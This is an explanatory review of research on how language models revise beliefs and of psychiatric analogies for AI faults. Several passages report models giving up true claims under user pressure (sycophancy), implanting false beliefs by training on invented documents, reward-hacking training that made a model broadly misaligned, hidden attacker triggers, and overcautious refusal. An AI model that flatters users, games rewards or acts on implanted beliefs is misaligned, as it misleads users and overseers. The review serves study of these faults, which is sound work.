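The other standard is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with outright beliefs instead of probabilities. Someone who learns a new sentence should accept it, stay consistent, and give up as little as possible. The theory treats withdrawing a belief separately, as "contraction", which removes the belief without adding its opposite. A person who drops the claim about the car after losing the only witness should have no opinion about it, rather than conclude that the street was empty.

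The difficult part of revising beliefs is deciding which to give up. Hase and colleagues note that the usual advice is to give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but philosophers haven't agreed on how to identify them. Bayes' theorem has a related problem, since the right response to evidence depends on everything else one believes. Someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots has to decide whether both are American or both Canadian. A model's surprising conclusion may therefore come from unusual background beliefs rather than bad revision.

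### How people fall short

People depart from Bayes' theorem in fairly regular ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula from economics, Grether's model, that covers several of them:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' theorem is the case where α and β are both 1. When β is below 1, the person gives the evidence too little weight. With β = 0.5, the witness would raise the credence from 0.5 to only 0.67. When α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to how likely the claim was to begin with. If the starting credence is 0.1, the witness should raise it to 0.31, but with α = 0.5 the credence rises to 0.57.

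Retractions cause a different kind of failure. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, and the "continued influence effect" is the tendency to keep reasoning from information one knows to be retracted. In a classic 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, but a later one said that the closet had actually been empty. Many readers remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. The effect shrank when the correction came with another possible cause, which suggests that people are reluctant to leave a gap in their explanation.

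### Larger models are more Bayesian

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from five families on short texts about, for example, a speaker's favourite author. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after adding a piece of evidence, such as a remark that the speaker prefers social observers. Separately, they measured the probability the model assigned to that remark when the speaker admired Austen and when the speaker admired Shakespeare. Under Bayes' theorem, these two probabilities determine how far the evidence should shift the model's relative probabilities for the two authors.

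The researchers correlated the expected changes with the actual ones across 6,460 such comparisons, with both on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights scored 0.74. Across all the models, the coefficient was strongly correlated with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

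The changes in credence were all too small, which a high correlation does not rule out. The Qwen model moved about 0.48 times as far as it should have. In the witness example, that would take its credence from 0.5 to about 0.66 instead of 0.8. This is equivalent to a β of 0.48 in Grether's formula, so it looks just like human conservatism. But Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was larger when the evidence was a less probable piece of text, which suggests that it may come from how they measured credences. The test also checks only whether a model's credences are consistent with one another, so a model with absurd ideas about Austen's readers could get a perfect score.

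In a test closer to real deliberation, Cheng and colleagues split transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence and revealed them to models acting as the court. Without instructions on how to reason, large models such as GPT-5 convicted more often as the evidence got stronger, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. Where the pieces were roughly independent, the models' stated credences correlated moderately with Bayesian credences. Large models could also follow a biased formula when given one in the prompt, so simulating a juror with human biases apparently requires asking for those biases.

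Models also depart from Bayes' theorem after they have committed to an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence with and without a record of their first answer, a comparison that is impossible with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer, and more reluctant to change it, when they were shown that they had given it. Yet they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. Some people likewise defend a choice because it was theirs, but one would not expect a stubborn person to give opposing advice extra weight.

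### Training a model to update

How a model revises its beliefs depends on its training, which developers can change. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

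Researchers trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the flights that users wanted. They trained another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant starts out knowing nothing about the user. The copy trained on the recommendations matched the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, and the other copy matched it in 69%. The original model was near chance (33%).

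A model trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant should imitate it better, so the evidence from inside the network is more interesting. Using probes, the researchers could read a credence about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, and it was closer to the correct credence in the copy with Bayesian training. When they transplanted that copy's internal beliefs into the copy trained on true answers, the recipient's recommendations improved, though not to the same level. The representation therefore functions partly as a belief, at least in one narrow task. The copy trained on true answers also held more information about the user than it used. One explanation is that correct answers, unlike an ideal reasoner's guesses, give no indication of how sure anyone should have been.

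### When the support for a belief disappears

Models differ most clearly from the readers of the warehouse story when evidence is retracted. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score.

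The models were right only 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same, but 93.1% of the time when it should have changed because someone else had the highest score. When they wrote out a brief reason before answering, the lower figure rose to 74.5%. Telling models to consider the remaining evidence improved accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on this task but didn't improve it on one of the harder logic tasks.

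People in the warehouse experiment kept a conclusion that had lost its support, whereas these models mostly gave up a conclusion that still had some. In AGM terms, the models gave up too much. Some of their written reasons show how this happened. In these, the models treated the candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the others.

The pattern reversed for models that answered directly on bAbI, a set of short stories in which people and objects move around. They did slightly worse when the answer should have changed (56.4% against 64.5%), which is closer to the human failing. Park and colleagues also did not run the test on people. Someone who hears "B no longer has priority, so who should be chosen?" may well suspect that the answer is no longer B, because otherwise the question would be pointless. Some of the models' errors could come from the same reasonable guess.

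### Do the same arguments persuade them?

On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster marks any reply that changed their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply changed their view.

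The models agreed with the real posters between 54% and 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These figures are low, but a stranger reading the same posts might not do much better, since whether an argument works depends on who is reading it. More tellingly, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

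Models and people both favoured long replies with links to sources. People were more often persuaded by replies that added new material, whereas models preferred replies that kept to the vocabulary of the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though they made up only about 1% of replies.

A model can start with the same average beliefs as people and still revise them differently. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave models the profiles of people who had taken part in a study, and the models reproduced those people's average confidence in religious and scientific claims. In the study, people became less confident in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called its mechanism a mystery. The models' religious confidence did not change, and their confidence in science fell more than the people's had. Matching the public's survey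 answers therefore doesn't show that a model would respond to a new argument as the public would, which is another reason to test each new use separately.

### Yielding without evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have traced it to post-training, in which human raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them. It differs from belief revision because the model changes its answer to match the user's view rather than the evidence.

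A user's objection usually carries a little information about whether an answer is right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users are twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. One objection should lower the model's confidence to 82%, which isn't enough to change the answer. Hearing the same objection again should lower its confidence very little, because someone who has objected once will probably repeat it whether or not the answer is wrong.

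Sokol and colleagues looked for beliefs that survive this kind of pressure. They picked five claims that ought to be secure, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, and argued against each one for 20 turns. Some turns told the model that friends should trust each other. Others argued that the model has no real knowledge, only statistics from its training text, and so can't be certain of anything.

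All eight models from October 2025 abandoned claims they had firmly defended at first. DeepSeek Reasoner wrote that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. Some of the eight successor models from February 2026 rejected the appeals to friendship, but they too eventually abandoned claims, mostly in response to the philosophical arguments.

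This result is less serious than it sounds. A model failed on a claim if it gave way, even by suspending judgment, at any turn in any of five runs, which came to 100 replies per claim. A model that gave way at random in 1% of its replies would have a 63% chance of failing. The researchers also did not try their script on people or on less important claims, so the experiment can't show whether models protect central beliefs better than trivial ones.

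The two sorts of pressure also revealed different weaknesses. A model that gives way to friendship is being sycophantic, because friendship has no bearing on the shape of the Earth. Giving way to an argument about the limits of its knowledge means following an argument too far. Many people would answer that they can't refute the argument but that two and two still make four. That answer fits the AGM theory, because doubting arithmetic means giving up a great deal to save one premise in a conversation. According to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models gave that answer when it gave way.

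### Is it conformity?

The obvious human comparison is Solomon Asch's experiment of the 1950s. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a standard line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, but participants often went along with the group. People may conform because they take others' answers as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to be accepted or avoid conflict, which psychologists call normative influence.

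*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) applies these categories to models, classing deference under uncertainty as informational and sycophancy as normative. The first classification fits fairly well. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a gap in a sentence such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest". They repeated the question 100 times to see which words each model used, then told the model that other participants had all chosen a different word.

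With ten other participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if it was one they sometimes used themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but which meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The models were swayed mainly between defensible words, where it is sensible to consider other people's choices, whereas Asch's participants denied what they could see. The researchers warn, though, that a series of small, plausible steps might lead a model to an answer it would have rejected outright.

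The second match is weaker. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) noted that a conformity test both repeats a wrong answer and presents it as somebody's belief. They separated these two factors in six small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read some inserted lines, and answered again.

| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
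|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurs without a group, and attributing the answer to unnamed people made the effect slightly smaller. The wrong answer had about the same effect (67.7%) when it appeared in a corrupted log file, where agreeing with it would not win anyone's approval. This counts against the objection that a model may take any unattributed line as the user's own opinion.

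Larger models may well behave differently, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that models respond to social pressure itself. It also notes that few experiments vary the conditions that should strengthen this pressure in people, such as whether others will see the answer and whether the relationship will continue. A model that gives in just as much in private as in public isn't trying to be accepted. If training rewarded agreement and the model now agrees no matter what is at stake, its sycophancy is more like a habit than like the conformity of Asch's participants. Changing what raters reward is then more promising than reassuring the model.

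Chen and colleagues reduced this yielding by asking models to predict whether a reply would persuade somebody else, instead of asking them to play the poster. All eight models became harder to persuade. The share of judgments in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an unsuccessful argument fell from 37.6% to 8.6%, but the model also began to miss most of the arguments that had worked. People tend to make the opposite error, thinking that others are more easily persuaded than they are themselves.

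### Two places to change a mind

Human belief revision is a poor guide to language models, mainly because people have more or less one memory, while a model can take in new information through either its context or its weights. Someone who becomes convinced on Monday that a colleague has moved to Germany will usually still think so on Tuesday, and will stop inviting the colleague to lunch. A model given the same news in its context loses it when a new conversation starts, whereas news stored in its weights affects every conversation.

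Language models often don't fully believe new information in their context, even while it is still there. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a model's instructions and counted how often it used them as its own knowledge, without mentioning where they came from. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always cited the instructions. It behaved like a person who has agreed to assume something for an exercise.

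The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new facts in the prompt as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions. It still abandoned them more readily under push-back than a model that had learned the fact in its weights.

### Editing a fact and its consequences

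Developers want to correct a single outdated fact without retraining the whole model. From about 2021, researchers developed "model editing" methods, which adjust a model's weights until it gives a new answer to a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is". Hase and colleagues argue that model editing is belief revision, and they list twelve open problems with it.

Editing a language model gives it a new claim without a source or a reason. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London will ask who says so, and perhaps conclude that it is a joke, whereas an editing method only makes the model more likely to output "London". It is also unclear what should follow from a drastic edit. If a model is edited to say that the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also say that the rocks the Apollo astronauts brought back are cheese. Pre-training rewards only predicting the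 next token in a fixed body of text, so there is no particular reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to produce a rational change of mind.

Hase and colleagues measured this failure exactly by training a small model from scratch on an artificial world in which some facts make others likely. For example, people who studied at a certain school of architecture usually become architects. When an edit changes someone's school to that one, a Bayesian reasoner with the same data becomes more confident that the person is an architect. The edited models gave the new answer about the school, but their probabilities for the related facts kept diverging from the Bayesian ones. People who correct one belief also miss some of its consequences, but usually not the obvious ones.

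### How deep can an implanted fact go?

Later researchers had more success when they stopped relying on targeted edits to the weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make a 70-billion-weight Llama model believe something false, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They put the claim in the prompt, edited the weights directly, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true.

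They then tested how deeply the model held the belief in three ways: whether it used the claim in distantly related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget; whether it defended the claim when another model argued against it for four turns; and whether a probe inside the network classified the claim as true. Direct editing did poorly on all three tests. Prompting affected distantly related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. The model trained on documents used the claim widely, and in debate it often argued that its opponent should accept it.

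Training was less effective at implanting implausible beliefs. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A strict probe could tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, except the most plausible ones, though it may have partly detected the style of the invented documents. Well-supported beliefs resisted change, which is one of the more human features of these results. W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web in which those at the centre are the hardest to overturn, because so many others depend on them.

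However, a belief can pass all of these behavioural tests and still not function as a belief should. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, or cheating on a task, as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to state this view, apply it in related contexts and defend it in debate. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. If the model really regarded cheating as acceptable, it should not have taken learning to cheat as a sign of anything bad about its own character.

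The model still became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, did prevent the misalignment, even though the same idea had failed to do so as an apparent belief in the model's weights.

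Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to overcome an existing association between cheating and bad character. When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new association, between cheating and certain ethical opinions, later training brought out those opinions. Developers therefore can't rely on questioning a model, even with hostile questions, to find out whether it has really accepted a correction. A better check is to train the model a little further on something related and see whether it learns what a model that believed the correction would learn.

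## Can a machine have a mental disorder?

Language models sometimes assert falsehoods that nobody implanted, such as references to articles that don't exist. This is usually called "hallucination", which is also the name of a psychiatric symptom. Headline writers have also called AIs psychopaths, and researchers have described chatbots as anxious, addicted and helpless. Some of these labels are just vivid names for a fault, while others come with a claim that a process in the machine corresponds to a disorder in people. Some researchers hope to test psychological treatments on language models before offering them to patients.

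### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers in language processing and image enhancement used the word "hallucination" as early as the 1980s, according to Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023). In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. The article objects to the word because it implies perception, and a chatbot that invents a reference hasn't misperceived anything.

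Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, suggest replacing "hallucination" with another psychiatric term, "confabulation". People with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, sometimes confabulate, filling gaps in their memory with invented details that they believe. Unlike "hallucination", the term doesn't imply a sensory experience. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also prefers it. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo would instead name specific errors in reasoning, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising.

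"Confabulation" describes the behaviour well. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, point out that leading questions encourage it in people and chatbots alike. Eyewitnesses who hear that two cars "smashed into" each other may later remember broken glass, and a chatbot asked to explain why vaccines cause autism may accept the false premise. But de Boer and colleagues say the likeness is in behaviour rather than mechanism. Human memory normally has something like a check on whether a recollection fits with everything else, and people confabulate when that check fails. A language model may never have had much of one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a simpler explanation: training rewards fluent answers more than it rewards admitting ignorance.

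Smith and colleagues extend the comparison to brain anatomy. Because confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, they liken a language model to an unsupervised left hemisphere, and a human checking its answers to the missing right hemisphere. This seems to add very little. Nothing in a language model corresponds to the damaged hemisphere, and it is clear without neuroanatomy that a doctor should check a chatbot's medical advice.

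"Hallucination" suits speech recognition better. Whisper, an OpenAI system that turns recordings into text, sometimes adds words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording contains silence or unclear speech. People also hallucinate voices more often when their hearing is poor. De Boer and colleagues cite a finding that each decibel of hearing loss multiplies the odds by 1.02, so a loss of 30 decibels would raise them by about 80%. The two are probably alike because any system that guesses words from a weak signal has to rely on its expectations. The analogy is less useful for explaining the content of hallucinations. The voices that people hear are often threatening, and 38% of Whisper's additions contained something explicitly harmful, such as violence, but the violence in Whisper's additions came from patterns in its training data.

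A narrower definition of "confabulation" has turned out to be useful to engineers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the word covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Such errors show up when researchers ask the same question repeatedly, group the answers by meaning, and measure how spread out the groups are:

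semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers with a given meaning. If six of ten answers name one variant and four name another, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is zero. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time and also score zero, so the method misses that kind of error. Such errors have a different cause and need a different remedy.

This label implies that the answers will vary, which is a reason to ask the question again. But it draws little on psychiatry, since an engineer who had never heard of Korsakoff's syndrome could have called these "arbitrary errors" and built the same detector.

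### The psychopath comparison

Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal with a diagnosis of psychopathy, wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This reminds people of language models, which learn from text. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) identifies two features that psychopaths and AI agents share. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can still choose effective means to their ends.

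The comparison only works for some psychopaths and some AIs. The standard checklist for psychopathy includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term plans. These traits would make someone a poor strategist, so Nerantzi has in mind the "successful" psychopath, who is callous and manipulative but not erratic. The AIs in the comparison are agents that developers design to achieve assigned goals as well as possible.

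Even where an AI agent resembles a psychopath, the causes differ. A psychopath is sentient and could in principle feel guilt, while an AI agent, as far as anyone can show, isn't sentient. This matters because we would like to infer one trait from another, and human evidence gives little reason to expect that a lack of emotion makes for cold, efficient planning. Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He then struggled to choose a time for a doctor's appointment and took foolish risks.

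Nerantzi also describes both kinds of agent as self-interested, but this doesn't follow for the AI. An agent that pursues whatever goal its users assign has no interests of its own in the ordinary sense, so the comparison misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the AI will lie for personal gain.

Nerantzi's own use of the analogy, in the law, is safer. If a court holds a psychopath responsible for a crime even though he can't feel guilt, it can't excuse an AI agent solely because the agent lacks moral emotions, though it could find other reasons, such as the agent's lack of consciousness. This argument depends only on both lacking an emotion, whatever the cause, so it holds despite the differences that make the comparison unreliable for predicting behaviour.

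### A diagnostic manual for machines

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) offer a much larger set of labels, modelled on psychiatric manuals. They list 32 dysfunctions on seven axes, from failures of knowledge to failures of values, many with a Latin name. Inventing facts is called Synthetic Confabulation, or *Confabulatio Simulata*, and getting stuck in repetitive reasoning is called Obsessive-Computational Disorder. At the far end of the range is Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete.

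The authors stress that the scheme is an analogy and that machines don't literally suffer from mental illness. They expect it to give engineers a common vocabulary and help them anticipate new faults and find remedies. To count as a dysfunction, a fault must be persistent, follow a pattern, and seriously impair the system or its alignment with human aims.

Parasitic Hyperempathy is a good entry to test because researchers have studied the fault under its ordinary name, sycophancy. The label applies to an AI that puts a user's apparent emotional comfort ahead of the facts. If it is accurate, a model should give way far more often when the user seems upset, and hardly at all when nobody's feelings are at stake. If the model is simply repeating claims it finds in its context, the user's feelings should make little difference. This second explanation fits Hu and Qu's small models better, since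 they gave way even to a corrupted log file. The label could still fit a larger model that gives way mainly to distress, but researchers would need to test for that difference.

The manual is more helpful when it compares two faults. It places Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, in which an AI becomes so anxious about morality that it stops being useful, on the same axis as Parasitic Hyperempathy. Watson and Hessami trace both to well-meant training that went too far. This suggests that developers who train a model to be firmer with users should check that it hasn't also begun to refuse harmless requests. But the useful idea here is that training can overshoot, and an engineer could explain that without the psychological language.

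A deeper problem with guiding remedies in this way is that *Psychopathia Machinalis* sorts faults by behaviour rather than cause. It notes that a hidden trigger planted by an attacker could appear as Personality Inversion, the emergence of a hostile persona. Harmful training data could also produce that behaviour. The first calls for finding the trigger and the second for new training, but the diagnosis doesn't show which remedy is needed. A shared list of symptoms may still be useful to a user reporting an incident, who sees only behaviour.

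### What is a machine's function, and who is harmed?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) describes mental disorders as deviations in thought, feeling or action that people consider dysfunctional and suitable for treatment. Jerome Wakefield's more exact definition is that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, in which an internal mechanism can't perform its natural function and this harms the person by the standards of their society. A mechanism's natural function is the effect that explains why it evolved, so a heart that can't pump blood is dysfunctional. Being unable to fly isn't a dysfunction, even if it is unwelcome, because human arms didn't evolve for flight.

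Machines didn't evolve, so they have no natural functions in this sense. *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs* (Fagerberg, 2022) extends the idea to artefacts by defining an artefact's function as the effect for which its designers made it. That works for a corkscrew, but a language model is trained in stages with different aims. Pre-training adjusted the network to predict text, and a false sentence that sounds like something a person would write may fully serve that function. Developers then trained the model to be an accurate assistant, and the same sentence fails by that standard.

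Sycophancy is even harder to classify. Developers didn't want it, but human raters preferred agreeable answers, so training selected for agreement. Sycophancy is a dysfunction if a model's function is what its developers intended, but not if its function is what training rewarded. This problem doesn't arise for hearts, because evolution had no intentions that could differ from what it selected.

Human psychology has a similar puzzle. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner taught an infant, "Little Albert", to fear rats and other furry things. His fear was plausibly a disorder, although his capacity to learn had worked normally. The models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code resemble Albert only in that the learning procedure worked and the problem was in what they learned.

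Wakefield's definition also requires harm to whoever has the condition, which is harder for a machine to meet. A chatbot that invents a drug dose may harm a patient and embarrass its developer, but neither is harm to the chatbot. Nobody has shown that things can go badly for a language model from its own point of view, or that it has one. Ashrafian similarly argues, in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, that an artificial intelligence could become mentally ill only if it had first achieved some consciousness, sentience and rationality. On Wakefield's definition, there are no good grounds at present for diagnosing a machine with a mental disorder. That still leaves open whether a machine can reproduce one of the processes behind a human disorder.

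### Can a mind have a bug?

Philosophers have also made the opposite comparison, using faults in computers to understand disorders in people. David Papineau imagines two people using the same word processor, one on a PC and one on a Macintosh. Whenever either tries to double-space a passage, the program deletes it. Both computers are working properly, and the fault is in the software. Papineau and Wakefield conclude that a mind could likewise be disordered while the brain was healthy. They meant this as an answer to critics of psychiatry such as Thomas Szasz, who held that a mental illness without a brain disease isn't real.

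Fagerberg replies that software can fail while the hardware works only because software has its own designers. The engineers who built the computer wanted it to run any program, and may never have thought about double-spacing. Minds and brains have no such division of labour. Fear evolved because brains that produced it kept their owners alive, so producing fear is a function of the brain, and a failure of fear is a failure of the brain. The same is true of learned skills, since a person learns to read through changes in the brain. This argument is convincing as long as functions come from a history of selection, the theory Papineau and Wakefield themselves rely on. Someone with a different theory of disorder could keep the analogy.

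The same reasoning applies fairly clearly to language models. A flawless chip can run a deeply flawed model because different people design the two. But developers shape the Assistant character by adjusting the network's weights, so a fault in the Assistant is also a fault in the network. If a user asks for a story about a despairing soldier, though, the despair in it isn't a fault, because the network is writing what the user asked for. Likewise, in any experiment where researchers give a model a distressing text and then ask how it feels, any distress it reports may be the network writing what the prompt called for.

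### GPT-4 after a trauma story

In the best known of these experiments, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire under three conditions. The questionnaire has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a score of up to 37 means little or no anxiety, and 45 or more means high anxiety.

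| Text before each statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| A trauma story | 67.8 |
| A trauma story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

The stories were first-person accounts of about 300 words. The one about a car accident raised the score to 61.6, and the one about military trauma raised it to 77.2. The most effective relaxation exercise, which GPT had written for chatbots, lowered the average to 35.6. A neutral text raised the score less than any of the stories and lowered it less than any of the exercises. The researchers also reworded the statements and shuffled the answer options to check that GPT-4 wasn't reciting answers from its training text or favouring one position on the list.

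Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores, and the best argument for their work is practical. People already tell chatbots about terrible experiences. Earlier research had found that anxiety-inducing prompts made models' answers more biased, so a chatbot might give someone worse help just after they describe the worst part of their story. Adding a calming paragraph to the context is far cheaper than retraining the model. The University of Zurich quotes Tobias Spiller, one of the researchers, as hoping this approach could make such systems more stable. The argument doesn't depend on GPT-4 feeling anything.

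But Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only GPT-4's answers to the questionnaire. They didn't test whether the relaxation text made its answers to users less biased, which a developer would need to know before adding the text to a product.

### Trying out therapies on a model

In June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues at TU Dresden proposed using language models to refine hypotheses and try out talking therapies before human trials. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes how they used standard psychological procedures to induce seven states, including sadness, worry and disgust, in six models. The models rated how strongly they felt each state, and a mindfulness exercise lowered the ratings. After the researchers induced sadness, models also completed sentences more negatively, a bias known from research on depression.

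In Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg compares language models to laboratory animals. Researchers can disable a gene in a mouse to study one aspect of a psychiatric condition without believing that the mouse has the condition. Mice can't talk, though, and therapists diagnose and treat people largely through language, which is what these models handle best. Researchers can also put a model through exactly the same procedure hundreds of times. It can play the patient in a therapy too risky to try on people, or send a mental-health app the kind of desperate messages its makers need to prepare for.

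This argument supports using language models to test apps, because an app has to cope with a message whatever produced it. It is weaker support for using them to test therapies. Wekenborg concedes that a model may recognise the study's design and respond as expected, but answers that what matters is that its output changes. For a therapy, the reason for the change matters too. Unlike a mouse in a depression study, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how sad people behave and what mindfulness is supposed to do for them.

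In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno, an outside expert, praises the study's use of a neutral comparison text, which lowered the ratings much less than the mindfulness exercise did. But there were only five runs per condition, sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels, and the researchers measured the bias towards negative words in just one model. Schulz and Scheuber add, from the study's own data, that the mindfulness text also lowered ratings by more than half in models in which nobody had induced any state. The exercise may therefore be changing only how the models fill in the scale.

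### Three criteria

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber set out what it would take to show that a state in a machine corresponds to a psychiatric process in people. They split the claim into three parts and gave each its own criterion:

- **Cause:** the machine changed, and its history caused the change.
- **Alternatives:** nothing except a process shared with people explains the change.
- **Correspondence:** the change fits one theory of the human process and not that theory's rivals.

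The first of these is unusually easy to meet with a machine, because a researcher can run an identical copy of the model without the distressing text, while a person has no duplicate who skipped the trauma. The researcher should also record whether the model has lost an ability or only changed what it tends to do, and how long the change lasts. In the 1950s, doctors learned that amphetamines could cause a psychosis indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia, and volunteers who later developed it on high doses recovered within days of stopping. The change in them was real, even though it didn't last. GPT-4's anxiety score was similarly temporary. It depended on a text in the context, so starting a new conversation would have removed the effect more completely than any of the relaxation exercises.

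The criterion about alternatives comes from clinical tests of memory. A low score may mean a poor memory, a bad day, or a patient who is pretending. Clinicians therefore include questions with two possible answers, on which somebody with no memory would be right about half the time. A patient who scores far below that probably knows the answers and is choosing the wrong ones. For a language model, the most important alternative is that the response is simply what the training text predicts for this input, which Schulz and Scheuber call the extrapolation explanation. Published writing often describes people as frightened after ambushes and calmer after breathing exercises, so a model could show the same pattern by predicting text.

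### Asking other models to predict the result

To test this explanation, Schulz and Scheuber have other language models forecast the result of an experiment. Each forecasting model receives the distressing text and a description of what the researchers will measure. It then predicts the score twice, once for a healthy adult who has read the text and once for a language model that has. The forecasting models must come from different developers than the model in the experiment, because a copy of that model might match its answers just by having the same weights.

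Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 predict how a person would respond. Their predictions roughly matched the direction and size of the rise and the fall, but not the score for each story. All three models also output statements that the study was unfamiliar, which makes it less likely that the predictions repeated the published result, but doesn't rule it out.

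These scores should barely change anyone's credence that GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state, because it would have been about as likely to produce them if it were merely continuing the text. They also aren't evidence that the state was absent, since a model in that state would have answered the same way.

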